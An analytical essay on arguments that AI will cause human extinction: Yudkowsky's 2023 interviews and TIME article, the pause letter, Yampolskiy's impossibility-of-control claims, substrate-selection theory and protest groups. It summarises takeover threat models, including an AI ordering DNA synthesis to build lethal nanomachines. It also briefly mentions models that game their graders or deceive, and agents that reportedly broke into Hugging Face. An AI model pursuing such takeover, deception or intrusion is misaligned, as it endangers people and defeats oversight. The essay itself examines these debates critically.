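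Barnett and colleagues complained in 2025 that there was no standard argument for doom that critics could answer. High pessimists can say that a weak AI's good behavior reveals little, because a superintelligence would have options that the weak AI lacked. If so, a weak AI's bad behavior should not reveal much either. Yudkowsky himself taught this rule in a 2007 essay called "Conservation of Expected Evidence." Someone who is 90% sure of doom, and who would become 92% sure after an experiment that is equally likely to go well or badly goes badly, must drop to 88% if it goes well:

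0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 88% = 90%

Some experiments have gone well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced all ten, and also worked in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers devised in up to eight hours. But the study measured success by benchmarks, and a model that acts to satisfy its grader might do well on a benchmark without becoming more trustworthy.

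In the 2025 discussion of MIRI's essay, a critic suggested a tougher standard. If methods against cheating kept working as models gradually became more capable, he would expect them to keep working through the next tenfold increase in effective computing power. Researchers could combine this with the test used on o3 to check whether the grader gap stayed near zero over several generations of models, including when the models had good reason to think nobody was watching.

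If a high pessimist thinks this result would be four times as likely in a world where alignment is manageable as in one headed for extinction, seeing it should lower a 95% estimate of doom to about 83%. Someone who would not lower their estimate at all has to explain why a model that passed would be no more likely to stay safe than one that failed.

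## Podcasts, a magazine article and open letters in 2023

Until 2023, high pessimists and their critics argued mostly on LessWrong and similar forums. Between February and May that year, their argument reached a mass audience. Yudkowsky gave several long interviews, a reporter quoted him at the White House, and the heads of three leading AI companies signed a public warning about extinction. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023.

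### From a cryptocurrency podcast to a proposed ban

The podcast Bankless released its interview with Yudkowsky on February 20, 2023. The hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, usually covered cryptocurrency, and they began by asking about ChatGPT. Yudkowsky said that ChatGPT was not smart enough to be dangerous, but that a superintelligence would kill everyone and that he knew of no way to prevent it. The hosts had planned to finish with questions about cryptocurrency, but dropped them as pointless. Adams recorded an introduction telling people not to listen unless they were ready for an existential crisis.

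Yudkowsky had time for podcasts because he was on sabbatical. He expected the interview to do more harm than good, though he thought a listener might think of something he had missed. He also said that anyone hoping for a political solution had not understood the technical problem, but five weeks later he proposed a worldwide ban.

He explained the change to another podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel. He had assumed the public would never support stopping AI, but friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry thought that not building it might be best. He still thought governments were very unlikely to agree, but it seemed foolish to him not even to say what they should do.

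In 2021 he had asked what a delay would be for if everyone died at the end. His answer now was to use the time to make people more intelligent. He thought this at least had a chance of going right, unlike building an extremely smart AI. He called it a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football.

### The pause letter and the TIME article

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter is dated March 22 but reached the press about a week later. Its signers called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the labs did not stop quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The institute explained in *FAQs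 about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that companies could keep running the systems they had already released.

The letter combines different worries, from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might replace people. The word "extinction" does not appear in it. It cites both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper mostly about harms that language models were already causing. People could therefore sign it without expecting a superintelligence.

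On March 29 TIME published Yudkowsky's response to the letter. He respected the signers and thought a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he had not signed because the letter was "understating the seriousness of the situation and asking for too little." AI had taken more than 60 years to get where it was, and he thought making a superintelligence safe could easily take half as long, or about 60 times the length of the proposed pause.

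He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the big clusters of GPUs (the chips used to train AI) and track every GPU sold. They would also limit the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved. For example, if better algorithms halved the computing power needed for the same result each year, the limit would have to halve each year just to keep AI from getting more capable. He might exempt AI that worked only on biology, which fits his hope of making people smarter, but he would drop the exemption if it complicated matters.

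In the article, Yudkowsky quotes an email from his partner, who had seen GPT-4 do well on standardized tests on the day her daughter Nina lost a tooth. He wrote that he and his partner were grieving because they did not expect Nina to grow up.

The next day, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked about the article at a White House briefing, according to *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). He quoted the prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People laughed. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he asked. She said the government had a comprehensive process in place. Doocy then asked whether President Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware, although Yudkowsky had written that the danger did not depend on whether AI was conscious.

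### The row over airstrikes

Much of the anger at the article was about how Yudkowsky proposed to enforce the ban. If a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would accept some risk of such an exchange. Many people online accused him of calling for violence, and some thought he was proposing nuclear first strikes. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that he wanted people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his policy was likely to cause.

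Yudkowsky replied on Twitter over the next two days. He said all laws ultimately rest on force, and that lawful force is different from private violence. He opposed many local restrictions on building, but did not think anyone should shoot a city councilor for enforcing them. He also denied proposing a nuclear first strike. He meant that countries should be willing to bomb a dangerous datacenter with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened to retaliate with nuclear ones. He wanted them to announce this in advance because he believed uncertainty about what would provoke war had led to both world wars.

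He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that attacking a country outside the agreement would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, as a precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt his policy.

The article supports Yudkowsky's denial, since it doesn't mention using nuclear weapons first. But the *Vice* headline had some basis, because he had ranked extinction by AI as worse than nuclear war. On *Bankless* he had also described a treaty under which the United States and China would use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a cluster, though he gave this as an example of something he could not see happening.

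Readers argued about the passage in an EA Forum thread on the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*. One pointed out that neither the strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor nor Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria had led to war. Another replied that Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons. A third put p(doom) below 20% and called bombing Chinese datacenters suicidal.

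A rough calculation shows how much depends on p(doom). Suppose the policy lowers the chance of extinction by *a*, but adds a chance *n* of a nuclear war that would kill a share *f* of humanity. Counting only people alive today, it saves lives on average if

a > n × f

If the policy adds a 10% chance of a war that would kill half of humanity, it has to lower the chance of extinction by more than 5 percentage points to reduce expected deaths. If it would halve the risk of extinction, someone with a p(doom) of 99% would expect that risk to fall by 49.5 points and support the policy, while someone with a p(doom) of 5% would expect it to fall by 2.5 points and oppose the policy.

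Another objection is that, even if p(doom) is very high, countries that feared AI enough to risk nuclear war could first impose sanctions or cut off the offender's supply of chips. Defenders of the article answered that its policy allowed for this and kept airstrikes as a last resort. People were still arguing about the sentence in 2026, when the podcaster Liron Shapira debated it with a critic and said that any strictly enforced treaty requires force if someone breaks it.

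### Explaining the argument to strangers

The podcaster Lex Fridman released an interview of more than three hours with Yudkowsky on March 30. The longest part, about 52 minutes, was on how AGI might kill people. Patel released his interview on April 6. Later that month, TED invited Yudkowsky to speak at a few days' notice. He spoke for six minutes without slides, according to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. A channel for TEDx, TED's local events, posted the talk early, and by May 7 it was circulating on LessWrong.

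Reliable audience figures are scarce. Copies of the YouTube listings, made at unknown dates, show 1.8 million views for Fridman's interview, 294,537 for Bankless and about 135,400 for Patel's. These counts exclude people who listened to the audio versions and may include views from long after the spring of 2023.

Yudkowsky had written his essays for readers who would follow a long chain of argument. When he addressed people unfamiliar with his work, he left out most of the mathematics and decision theory and used examples instead.

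| Earlier argument | What he told strangers |
|---|---|
| Intelligence can go with almost any goal | The AI neither loves nor hates you, but it can use your atoms for something else |
| Training may produce goals that nobody intended | Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but they use condoms |
| Human values are complicated, and losing one could ruin the future | Nobody could get a powerful AI to copy a strawberry, cell by cell, without destroying the world |
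| A superintelligence would defeat humanity | You cannot predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish, but you can predict that it will beat you |

Yudkowsky made a stronger claim with the strawberry example than in his 2009 essay on the fragility of value. It implies that people could not safely give an AI even one small, harmless task. The example was easier to understand and avoided any dispute about which values matter, but he still had to show that the AI would do something terrible while carrying out the task, and he relied on the comparison with evolution to do so.

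The chess example shows how someone could be sure of the result without knowing how it would happen. But chess players have opposing goals from the start, so the example doesn't help establish whether an AI would want something incompatible with human survival.

On *Bankless* he also compared AI to a laundry detergent that produces gold. The more detergent people pile up, the more gold they get, until the pile is big enough to set the atmosphere on fire. Nobody can calculate how big that is, and the people collecting the gold mock the idea that it could happen. He used the analogy to explain why companies would keep developing AI and why a ban would be hard to negotiate.

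Yudkowsky mentioned the intelligence explosion only briefly on *Bankless* and left it out of the *TIME* article, where he instead asked readers to imagine an alien civilization that thinks millions of times faster than humans. Readers didn't need to follow his old dispute with Hanson about how quickly AI would improve itself, but they had to take for granted that an AI like that could appear.

The interviewers repeatedly asked why an AI would want to kill anyone and how a program on the internet could do it. Adams asked why it would not leave Earth without harming anyone. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI that cared about people even slightly would spare them. But he thought getting it to care slightly was as hard as getting it to care completely, just as a computer that runs Windows for a tiny part of the day still needs all of Windows.

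To explain how an AI could kill everyone, Yudkowsky described an AI that emails instructions to laboratories that make DNA and proteins, then pays someone to mix what arrives in the mail. The mixture builds microscopic machines that multiply using sunlight and air, and a few days later everyone dies in the same second. In 2000 he had expected people to build such machines before AI arrived, but now he expected the AI to invent them. At TED, when the host asked for one or two ways this could happen, he said that his answer would become harder to follow as the technology in it became more advanced. He sounded evasive if he gave no specific story, but any he gave sounded like science fiction.

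Patel asked whether a model trained on human writing would begin with something like human psychology. Yudkowsky answered with his comparison to an actress, who does not become the characters she plays. He said this kind of training might make a good outcome ten times as likely, but that the result would be "0% instead of 0%." Patel objected that being wary was different from having no hope. He suggested several harmless motives an AI might end up with, and Yudkowsky replied that each added detail made a story less likely.

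That is true of any single story, but many unlikely good outcomes can add up to a substantial chance, just as MIRI adds up many ways for things to go badly. To justify near-certainty, he needed to show that the good outcomes are unlikely even when taken together, and he did not do that with Patel.

Adams wanted to disagree with Yudkowsky but admitted that he did not know enough to do so. *Bankless* later invited Hanson on for an episode called *Eliezer is Wrong. We're NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson*. Pope wrote his objections in response to the original interview.

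In the EA Forum discussion, a reader described sending the *TIME* article to four friends who did not work on AI. One could not see why AI would want to kill everyone but took the experts' word that it might, and favored slowing down. Another already had the intuition that something powerful, poorly understood and fast-moving was dangerous, but thought the article was overwrought and noticed gaps in its argument. This is a very small sample, but both of these friends supported caution without being persuaded that extinction was nearly certain.

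### Hinton and the one-sentence statement

Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May to speak more freely about the potential harms of AI, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). He said he no longer thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. Language models had impressed him, and he had come to suspect that digital systems could learn better than brains, partly because many copies of a model can share what each one learns. He reached this view largely from his own field rather than from Yudkowsky's arguments. Because he had helped invent the technology, people could not easily dismiss him as an outsider.

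On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton was among the first experts to see the statement, which then spread to the major AI labs. More than 350 people signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders did not sign.

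| | Pause letter | *TIME* article | May statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main request | Pause the largest training runs for at least six months | Ban large training runs everywhere, indefinitely | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority |
| Likelihood of extinction | Not discussed | The most likely result of building superhuman AI | Not stated |
| Enforcement | Governments step in if labs refuse | Military force if necessary | None |
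| Support | More than 1,000 signers in March, few from the leading labs | Yudkowsky alone | More than 350 signers, including the heads of three leading labs |

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. The statement does not specify how AI might cause extinction, when, or who should act. Someone who put the risk at 2% could sign as easily as someone who put it at 99%, since a 2% chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 160 million expected deaths. The executives could sign without promising to stop anything, and they continued to build more powerful systems.

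Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private. Yudkowsky had heard similar reports about researchers at OpenAI. The signatures made it much harder to say that only a few eccentrics worried about extinction, but they were not evidence that the signers thought it was almost certain.

### How much ChatGPT and GPT-4 mattered

Yudkowsky had discussed AI risk on Sam Harris's popular podcast in 2018 without a comparable reaction. His central claims had changed little since then, although he had become much gloomier. The larger change was that by 2023 millions of people had used a chatbot that could write essays and answer questions. *Bankless* began its interview by bringing up ChatGPT, the pause letter used GPT-4 as its threshold, and Hinton changed his mind largely because of what language models could do. Yudkowsky said AI had become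 powerful enough that he could say what he thought without completely bewildering people.

The new chatbots brought an audience and probably determined when the argument spread, but they alone do not explain why people talked about extinction. Someone who had just tried ChatGPT could more easily imagine losing a job or reading false news, and Roose listed both among the common fears of the time. The idea that a later system might kill everyone came from arguments that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others had been developing for two decades, and nonprofits that already took those arguments seriously were ready to organize the letters.

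## People outside MIRI who think doom is nearly certain

Some people agree with Yudkowsky that doom is nearly certain, but for different reasons. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks nobody could ever control a superintelligence, however long they prepared. The philosopher Forrest Landry and the writer Remmelt Ellen think self-sustaining machines would gradually make the Earth unlivable even if nobody gave them a bad goal. From 2023 onward, activists formed groups to stop the development of advanced AI. Their members range from people who think doom is nearly certain to artists who mainly worry about copyright.

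### Yampolskiy's case that control is impossible

Yampolskiy worked on AI safety for almost a decade before he decided the problem had no solution. When an interviewer from Info-Tech Research Group asked whether he put the chance of extinction within a hundred years at 99.99%, he answered, "Keep adding nines." In September 2026 he told the podcast The Great Simplification that his figure "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence." He compared the odds of building one to the odds of building a perpetual motion machine, which people would call zero.

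An uncontrolled superintelligence would not necessarily kill everyone. In an interview with Lex Fridman, Yampolskiy himself described a future in which people survive "like animals in a zoo" (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people count such an outcome as doom and others count only extinction. Someone who accepts that control is impossible needs another argument, such as MIRI's about strange goals, to conclude that everyone would die.

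Yampolskiy's case starts from limits on what people can know about a mind smarter than theirs. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a useful explanation of an AI's decision must be simpler than the whole model but keep everything relevant to the decision. Suppose a bank's AI rejects a mortgage application because of thousands of small interactions in the data. A short explanation would leave most of them out, and nobody could follow a complete one.

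His *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) argues by contradiction that no person can accurately predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions, and so would be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. The argument does not rule out predicting some useful facts about those decisions. For example, a player who cannot guess the chess engine Stockfish's next move still knows that it will be legal.

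In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), Yampolskiy pointed out that verification is limited because whoever or whatever checks a program could also be wrong, so something else must check the checker, and so on without end. Mathematicians have the same problem, and they reduce it by using proof-checking programs small enough for many people to inspect. This can make mistakes very rare, but it can't rule them out completely.

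In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) also argued that people have to trade control for safety. He imagined a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally stops in the middle of the highway, while a car that makes its own decisions stops at the gym because it predicts that the passenger would benefit from a workout. He thought that arrangements between these extremes gave up some control and some safety.

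Yampolskiy added a paradox about a machine that must follow every order. If someone tells it "Disobey!", it breaks the order whether it obeys or disobeys. This shows that no machine can follow every possible order, but a car that ignores a nonsensical order hurts nobody. People could settle for a machine that sometimes disobeys but never causes a catastrophe. Yampolskiy doubts that they could get even this, because the machine would have to avoid catastrophe forever.

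### When small risks add up to near-certainty

Yampolskiy told Fridman that people would have to write the most complex software ever with no bugs on the first try, then keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. He calls this a "perpetual safety machine." The arithmetic is the same as for an AI that risks corrupting its goals with every rewrite. If each of n trials independently fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is

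1 − (1 − p)^n

If each trial has a 1% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 500 trials is 99.3%. A trial might be a new version of the AI, an attack by hackers or a year of operation.

The result depends on the risk staying the same. If it starts at 1% and halves with each trial, the total risk never exceeds 2%.

| Assumption | Chance of catastrophe in 500 trials |
|---|---|
| Every trial has a 1% risk of catastrophe | 99.3% |
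| Every trial has a 0.1% risk of catastrophe | 39.4% |
| The risk starts at 1% and halves each time | 2.0% |
| Every trial has a 1% risk of failure, but only one failure in 1,000 is catastrophic | 0.5% |

More generally, catastrophe is certain in the long run only if the individual risks add up to infinity. They do if the risk starts at 1% and falls to a half, a third and a quarter of 1%, and so on. But even then the chance of a catastrophe in the first 500 trials is only about 6.6%, so a catastrophe can be certain eventually but unlikely for a long time.

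Yampolskiy expects the risk to grow. He told Fridman that defenders could keep up for a while, but that the gap in intelligence would become too large, and an attacker needs to find only one weakness. The risk could instead fall with each generation if the first superintelligence were trustworthy and could help check its successors, but nobody has measured which would happen.

Fridman objected that a system doing something unintended is very different from a system killing billions of people. Yampolskiy replied that failures do little damage today only because current systems can do little, and that the damage will grow with their abilities. This is a good reason to expect worse accidents, but a more capable system could also fail in many ways that kill nobody. To get near-certain extinction from the formula, he needs to estimate how often failures would be fatal as well as how often they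 would happen.

### What Rice's theorem does and does not rule out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has a given nontrivial property of behavior. A property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others do not. Never harming anyone seems to be such a property.

The proof can go through an older result about programs that run forever:

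1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever do harm.
2. Take any harmless program P. Write a new program that runs P and then does something harmful if P finishes.
3. The new program does harm exactly when P finishes, so the checker can tell whether P finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell this in every case, so the checker cannot exist.

The theorem applies to a checker that must give the right answer about every program. It does not show that any particular program is impossible to check. Yampolskiy agrees that people can verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe. A checker may also answer "don't know", and developers could then run only the programs it had proved safe.

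Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, use Rice's theorem to show that no general test can determine whether any given AI is aligned, but they conclude that developers should build alignment into an AI's design. They also want designs that guarantee the AI eventually stops. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) accepts that verification works for restricted kinds of programs, including some used in train scheduling, but argues that this would not help contain a superintelligence.

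A later paper, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that in any formal system people use to check AIs, some true statements about safety will have no proof. But developers need only one useful AI that they can prove safe, even if they have to reject many other safe ones. The harder problem is that nobody has produced such a proof for a powerful AI, or even stated precisely enough what it should prove.

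Yampolskiy accepts that, in theory, researchers could avoid the problem by designing a particular AI to be safe. He replies that they probably won't. In 2020 he estimated that a major machine learning conference had about 10,000 attendees, of whom perhaps 100 went to its safety workshop. He took this to mean that safety-minded researchers had about a 1% chance of building the first AGI. If each of them were ten times as productive as other researchers, their share would rise to

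(100 × 10) / (100 × 10 + 9,900) ≈ 9%

That leaves a 91% chance that the first AGI will be whatever was easiest to build.

Attendance at a workshop is a poor guide to who will build AGI, especially now that a few large companies with their own safety researchers make the leading models. But Yampolskiy was right that companies would not limit themselves to programs they could verify, since they train neural networks and test them afterward. His reply also turns the mathematical claim into a forecast about what developers will do. No law could get around a real mathematical impossibility, but people could refuse to build systems they cannot verify.

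Many of the other impossibility results have the same limitation. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) describes several of them as consequences of Rice's theorem, including the claim that nobody can recognize a superintelligence's harmful intentions in advance, so these are not independent reasons to think control will fail.

### Landry and Ellen on what machines would need

Landry and Ellen call their theory *Substrate Needs Convergence*. The "substrate" is the physical material a machine consists of. Ellen credits Landry with all the technical reasoning, which goes roughly as follows:

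1. An AGI that can maintain itself without people is a huge population of parts, including chips, robots, factories and pieces of code. These parts change as the system repairs, copies and redesigns them.
2. Some parts happen to change their surroundings in ways that help similar parts last longer or spread, so those parts become more common.
3. Machines and living things need different conditions. Oxygen keeps people alive, for example, but corrodes many metals.
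4. No control system can predict, detect and correct all the effects that the parts have on their surroundings. Over the long term, conditions come to suit the machines and leave the range in which people can survive.

Landry and Ellen's argument starts from selection among the parts, whereas instrumental convergence starts from an AI's goals. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, this selection creates the pressure even if no machine wants the result, and even an AI that sincerely tried to protect people would eventually lose control of the process. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary for general readers, says without qualification that any use of AGI will eventually end all carbon-based life on Earth.

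A reader of Ellen's essay *The Control Problem* asked why this had to happen when the machines could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen answered that his argument was about selection that nobody plans, while the reader was thinking of robots that plan where to go. Even if some machines left for space, those that stayed could make the Earth unlivable.

The theory is right that good intentions do not stop selection. But selection also requires parts to differ in ways they pass on to their copies. Computers can copy code almost perfectly and check for errors, which would leave much less variation for selection to act on. A control system also would not need to correct every effect. It might be enough to keep a few conditions, such as temperature and the composition of the air, within the range people can tolerate.

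The human body has a similar problem, since a cell that divides too often leaves more descendants. The body usually keeps such cells under control for decades, although cancer still kills many people. This partly supports Landry and Ellen, because the controls sometimes fail, but it also shows that imperfect controls can work for a long time. Landry and Ellen would need to show how fast the process would run to make a prediction about this century.

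The argument has also interested people who do not accept it. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped edit, takes no position on whether the argument is true, although its author became less skeptical after understanding the argument better.

### How these arguments differ from MIRI's

Yampolskiy noticed that he and Yudkowsky used "impossible" differently. Yudkowsky had explained that he meant "I can't see any way to do that", whereas Yampolskiy wanted a mathematical proof. Yudkowsky also said that if humanity had 200 years to work on alignment and no penalty for failing, he would feel "very relaxed" about its chances of solving it.

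| | MIRI | Yampolskiy | Landry and Ellen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could people ever build a safe superintelligence? | Yes, but probably not in time | No | No |
| Main reason for expecting disaster | Training gives no reliable control over an AI's goals, and people get only one try | Nobody can keep a system smarter than humanity free of serious failures forever | Selection would favor machines that make the Earth unlivable |
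| What a long delay could achieve | A solution to alignment | It could only postpone disaster | It could only postpone disaster |

The difference affects what each of them asks for. Yudkowsky wanted to use a ban to gain time, perhaps to make people more intelligent. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that a pause is not enough and that the ban must be permanent. He would still allow powerful AI for single tasks, such as predicting how proteins fold.

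It also affects what evidence could change their minds. A method that reliably gave an AI the intended goals would remove most of MIRI's reason for pessimism. It would not reassure Landry and Ellen, because their argument does not depend on the AI having bad goals. Yampolskiy would probably ask whether the method would still work after a hundred years of upgrades and attacks.

Yampolskiy told the Info-Tech interviewer that he kept meeting people whose reasons for expecting doom were independent of his, and that each one logically added another nine. This would work if the arguments really were independent. If each of three had a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But all three assume that people could not correct or switch off a superintelligence once it started to cause serious harm. If that assumption had an 80% chance of being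 true and each argument had a 90% chance of being right when it was, the three together would give

0.8 × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 80%

Adding more arguments that rest on the same assumption could never raise the total above 80%. Having several arguments therefore supports near-certainty less strongly than Yampolskiy suggests.

### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. PauseAI's *About Us* says he had put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the danger. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a March 2023 open letter inspired the group's name, and that the letter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, later became PauseAI's largest single funder.

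PauseAI held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It has since protested at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England and outside OpenAI's headquarters. Its volunteers also lobby politicians. In February 2026 it called a demonstration outside the European Parliament to demand negotiations on a global treaty.

The group wants to halt only the largest general-purpose models, until developers can prove them safe and keep them under democratic control. If Yampolskiy is right, nobody will ever prove them safe, so the pause would be permanent. Members who expect researchers to find such a proof can support the same pause as a temporary measure.

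PauseAI describes most of its members as techno-optimists, and people do not have to be nearly certain of doom to join. It publishes a list of well-known people's p(doom) estimates alongside other risks, including shark attacks and one round of Russian roulette (a one-in-six chance of death). Below the list, it says readers probably oppose letting companies gamble with the future "however high your p(doom) is."

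Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, leads PauseAI US, a separate organization. In a 2024 documentary she held a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI", which is close to the view that doom is nearly certain. But her group welcomes anyone who wants a pause, including actors who fear that companies will make digital copies of them.

### Stop AI and the hunger strikes

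Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were both involved in PauseAI before founding Stop AI in 2024. They wanted to use nonviolent civil disobedience, which PauseAI rejects, and Elmore said she "kicked them out." Stop AI demands a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence and says that further AI development will cause human extinction, according to KALW (2025), a San Francisco radio station.

Members of Stop AI have repeatedly blocked the entrances to OpenAI's San Francisco offices. On February 22, 2025, they chained and locked the front doors, sat down in front of them and refused to move to the public sidewalk. A jury later convicted one of the protesters, 68-year-old Wynd Kaufmyn, of trespassing and other offenses (San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*).

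Before a trial over earlier blockades, Stop AI announced that Kirchner and Reichstadter would argue that they had acted out of necessity, because OpenAI was building something that "could kill everyone." This is a weaker claim than the group's usual one. Kirchner had reasons besides extinction. He said he would find life "not worth living" if AI took over scientific discovery and people's jobs.

In September 2025 Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Ellen posted Trazzi's statement on LessWrong under the title *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*. In it, Trazzi urged the company's managers, directors and employees to do everything they could to stop the race toward more powerful AI. He said the race put people's lives at risk but did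 not say extinction was nearly certain.

The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Trazzi stopped after fainting, on the advice of two doctors, while Sheremet planned to continue. KALW reported that Stop AI's hunger strike lasted 30 days. Neither company stopped developing more powerful AI.

Some observers found the protesters more convincing than the researchers. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) contrasted Stop AI's posters, which read "AI WILL KILL US ALL", with researchers' calm, heavily qualified discussions of human extinction. He thought most people would be frantic if they believed there was a 10% to 50% chance of extinction within a year. Willingness to starve or go to jail is good evidence that someone believes what they say, but it does not make the belief more likely to be true.

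### Violence

PauseAI and Stop AI both reject violence, but two incidents have led critics to ask whether their warnings encourage it. In November 2025 Kirchner allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Callers then told police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both of its founders in 2025.

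On April 10, 2026, someone attacked Sam Altman's home with an incendiary device. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old Texan with attempted murder and attempted arson. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* reports his plea and his lawyer's statement that he had been having a mental health crisis.

The accused man had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. In one he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said none of the messages explicitly called for violence, and it condemned the attack in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI said someone firmly told him it would, and he stopped posting there.

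Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticized both groups, told Goldman that predictions of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. Two incidents are too few to establish how much the predictions contributed. Weiss-Blatt's concern is still reasonable, because when millions of people hear a message, some of them will be unstable.

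Campaigners also have practical reasons to oppose violence. *You can't trust violence*, an essay by an advocate of reducing AI risk, argues that attacks would discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to suppress protest and make international cooperation harder. Such attacks would set high pessimists back more than almost anyone, because they want a worldwide treaty.

### ControlAI

ControlAI lobbies governments. Andrea Miotti founded it in 2023 after working on policy at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Connor Leahy, who co-founded Conjecture and had earlier helped start a group that built open language models, has campaigned with him. In "The Compendium" (2024), Leahy, Miotti and three co-authors warned that the race to build AI far more capable than people was leading toward human extinction.

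Miotti's policy proposals fit MIRI's reasoning better than they fit Yampolskiy's. In "A Narrow Path", also from 2024, he and his co-authors proposed preventing superintelligence for 20 years while countries built the institutions and science needed to develop advanced AI safely. The plan makes sense only if people could use that time to make AI safe.

ControlAI briefs legislators and publishes a newsletter that relies heavily on news about AI companies. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (2026), Miotti and his colleague Tolga Bilge wrote that OpenAI had reportedly dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous. OpenAI had just announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking abilities, the most dangerous level in its safety framework. Readers can find this worrying without a theory of how a superintelligence would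 think. But the report is evidence about how companies manage danger, and someone could be alarmed by it and still think extinction unlikely.

By September 2026, bills to ban superintelligence had appeared in both the United States and Britain (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in *TIME* on September 23, Miotti (2026) argued for a ban and urged governments to act immediately instead of waiting for "another warning shot." The article appeared about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

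## MIRI's move to public advocacy and its 2025 book

Unlike PauseAI and ControlAI, which began as campaigns, MIRI took up campaigning only after its leaders had lost hope in their own research. In late 2023 Soares moved from chief executive to president, and Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, replaced him. As part of the new strategy, MIRI also hired two senior managers, one for research and one for communications, according to Stewart, who joined the communications team.

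### Why policy came before research

In MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, Bourgon wrote that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on. MIRI would try to increase the chance that major governments agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, and explain the danger to a wide audience. It would continue some technical research, although Bourgon doubted that this would succeed unless governments gave researchers more time.

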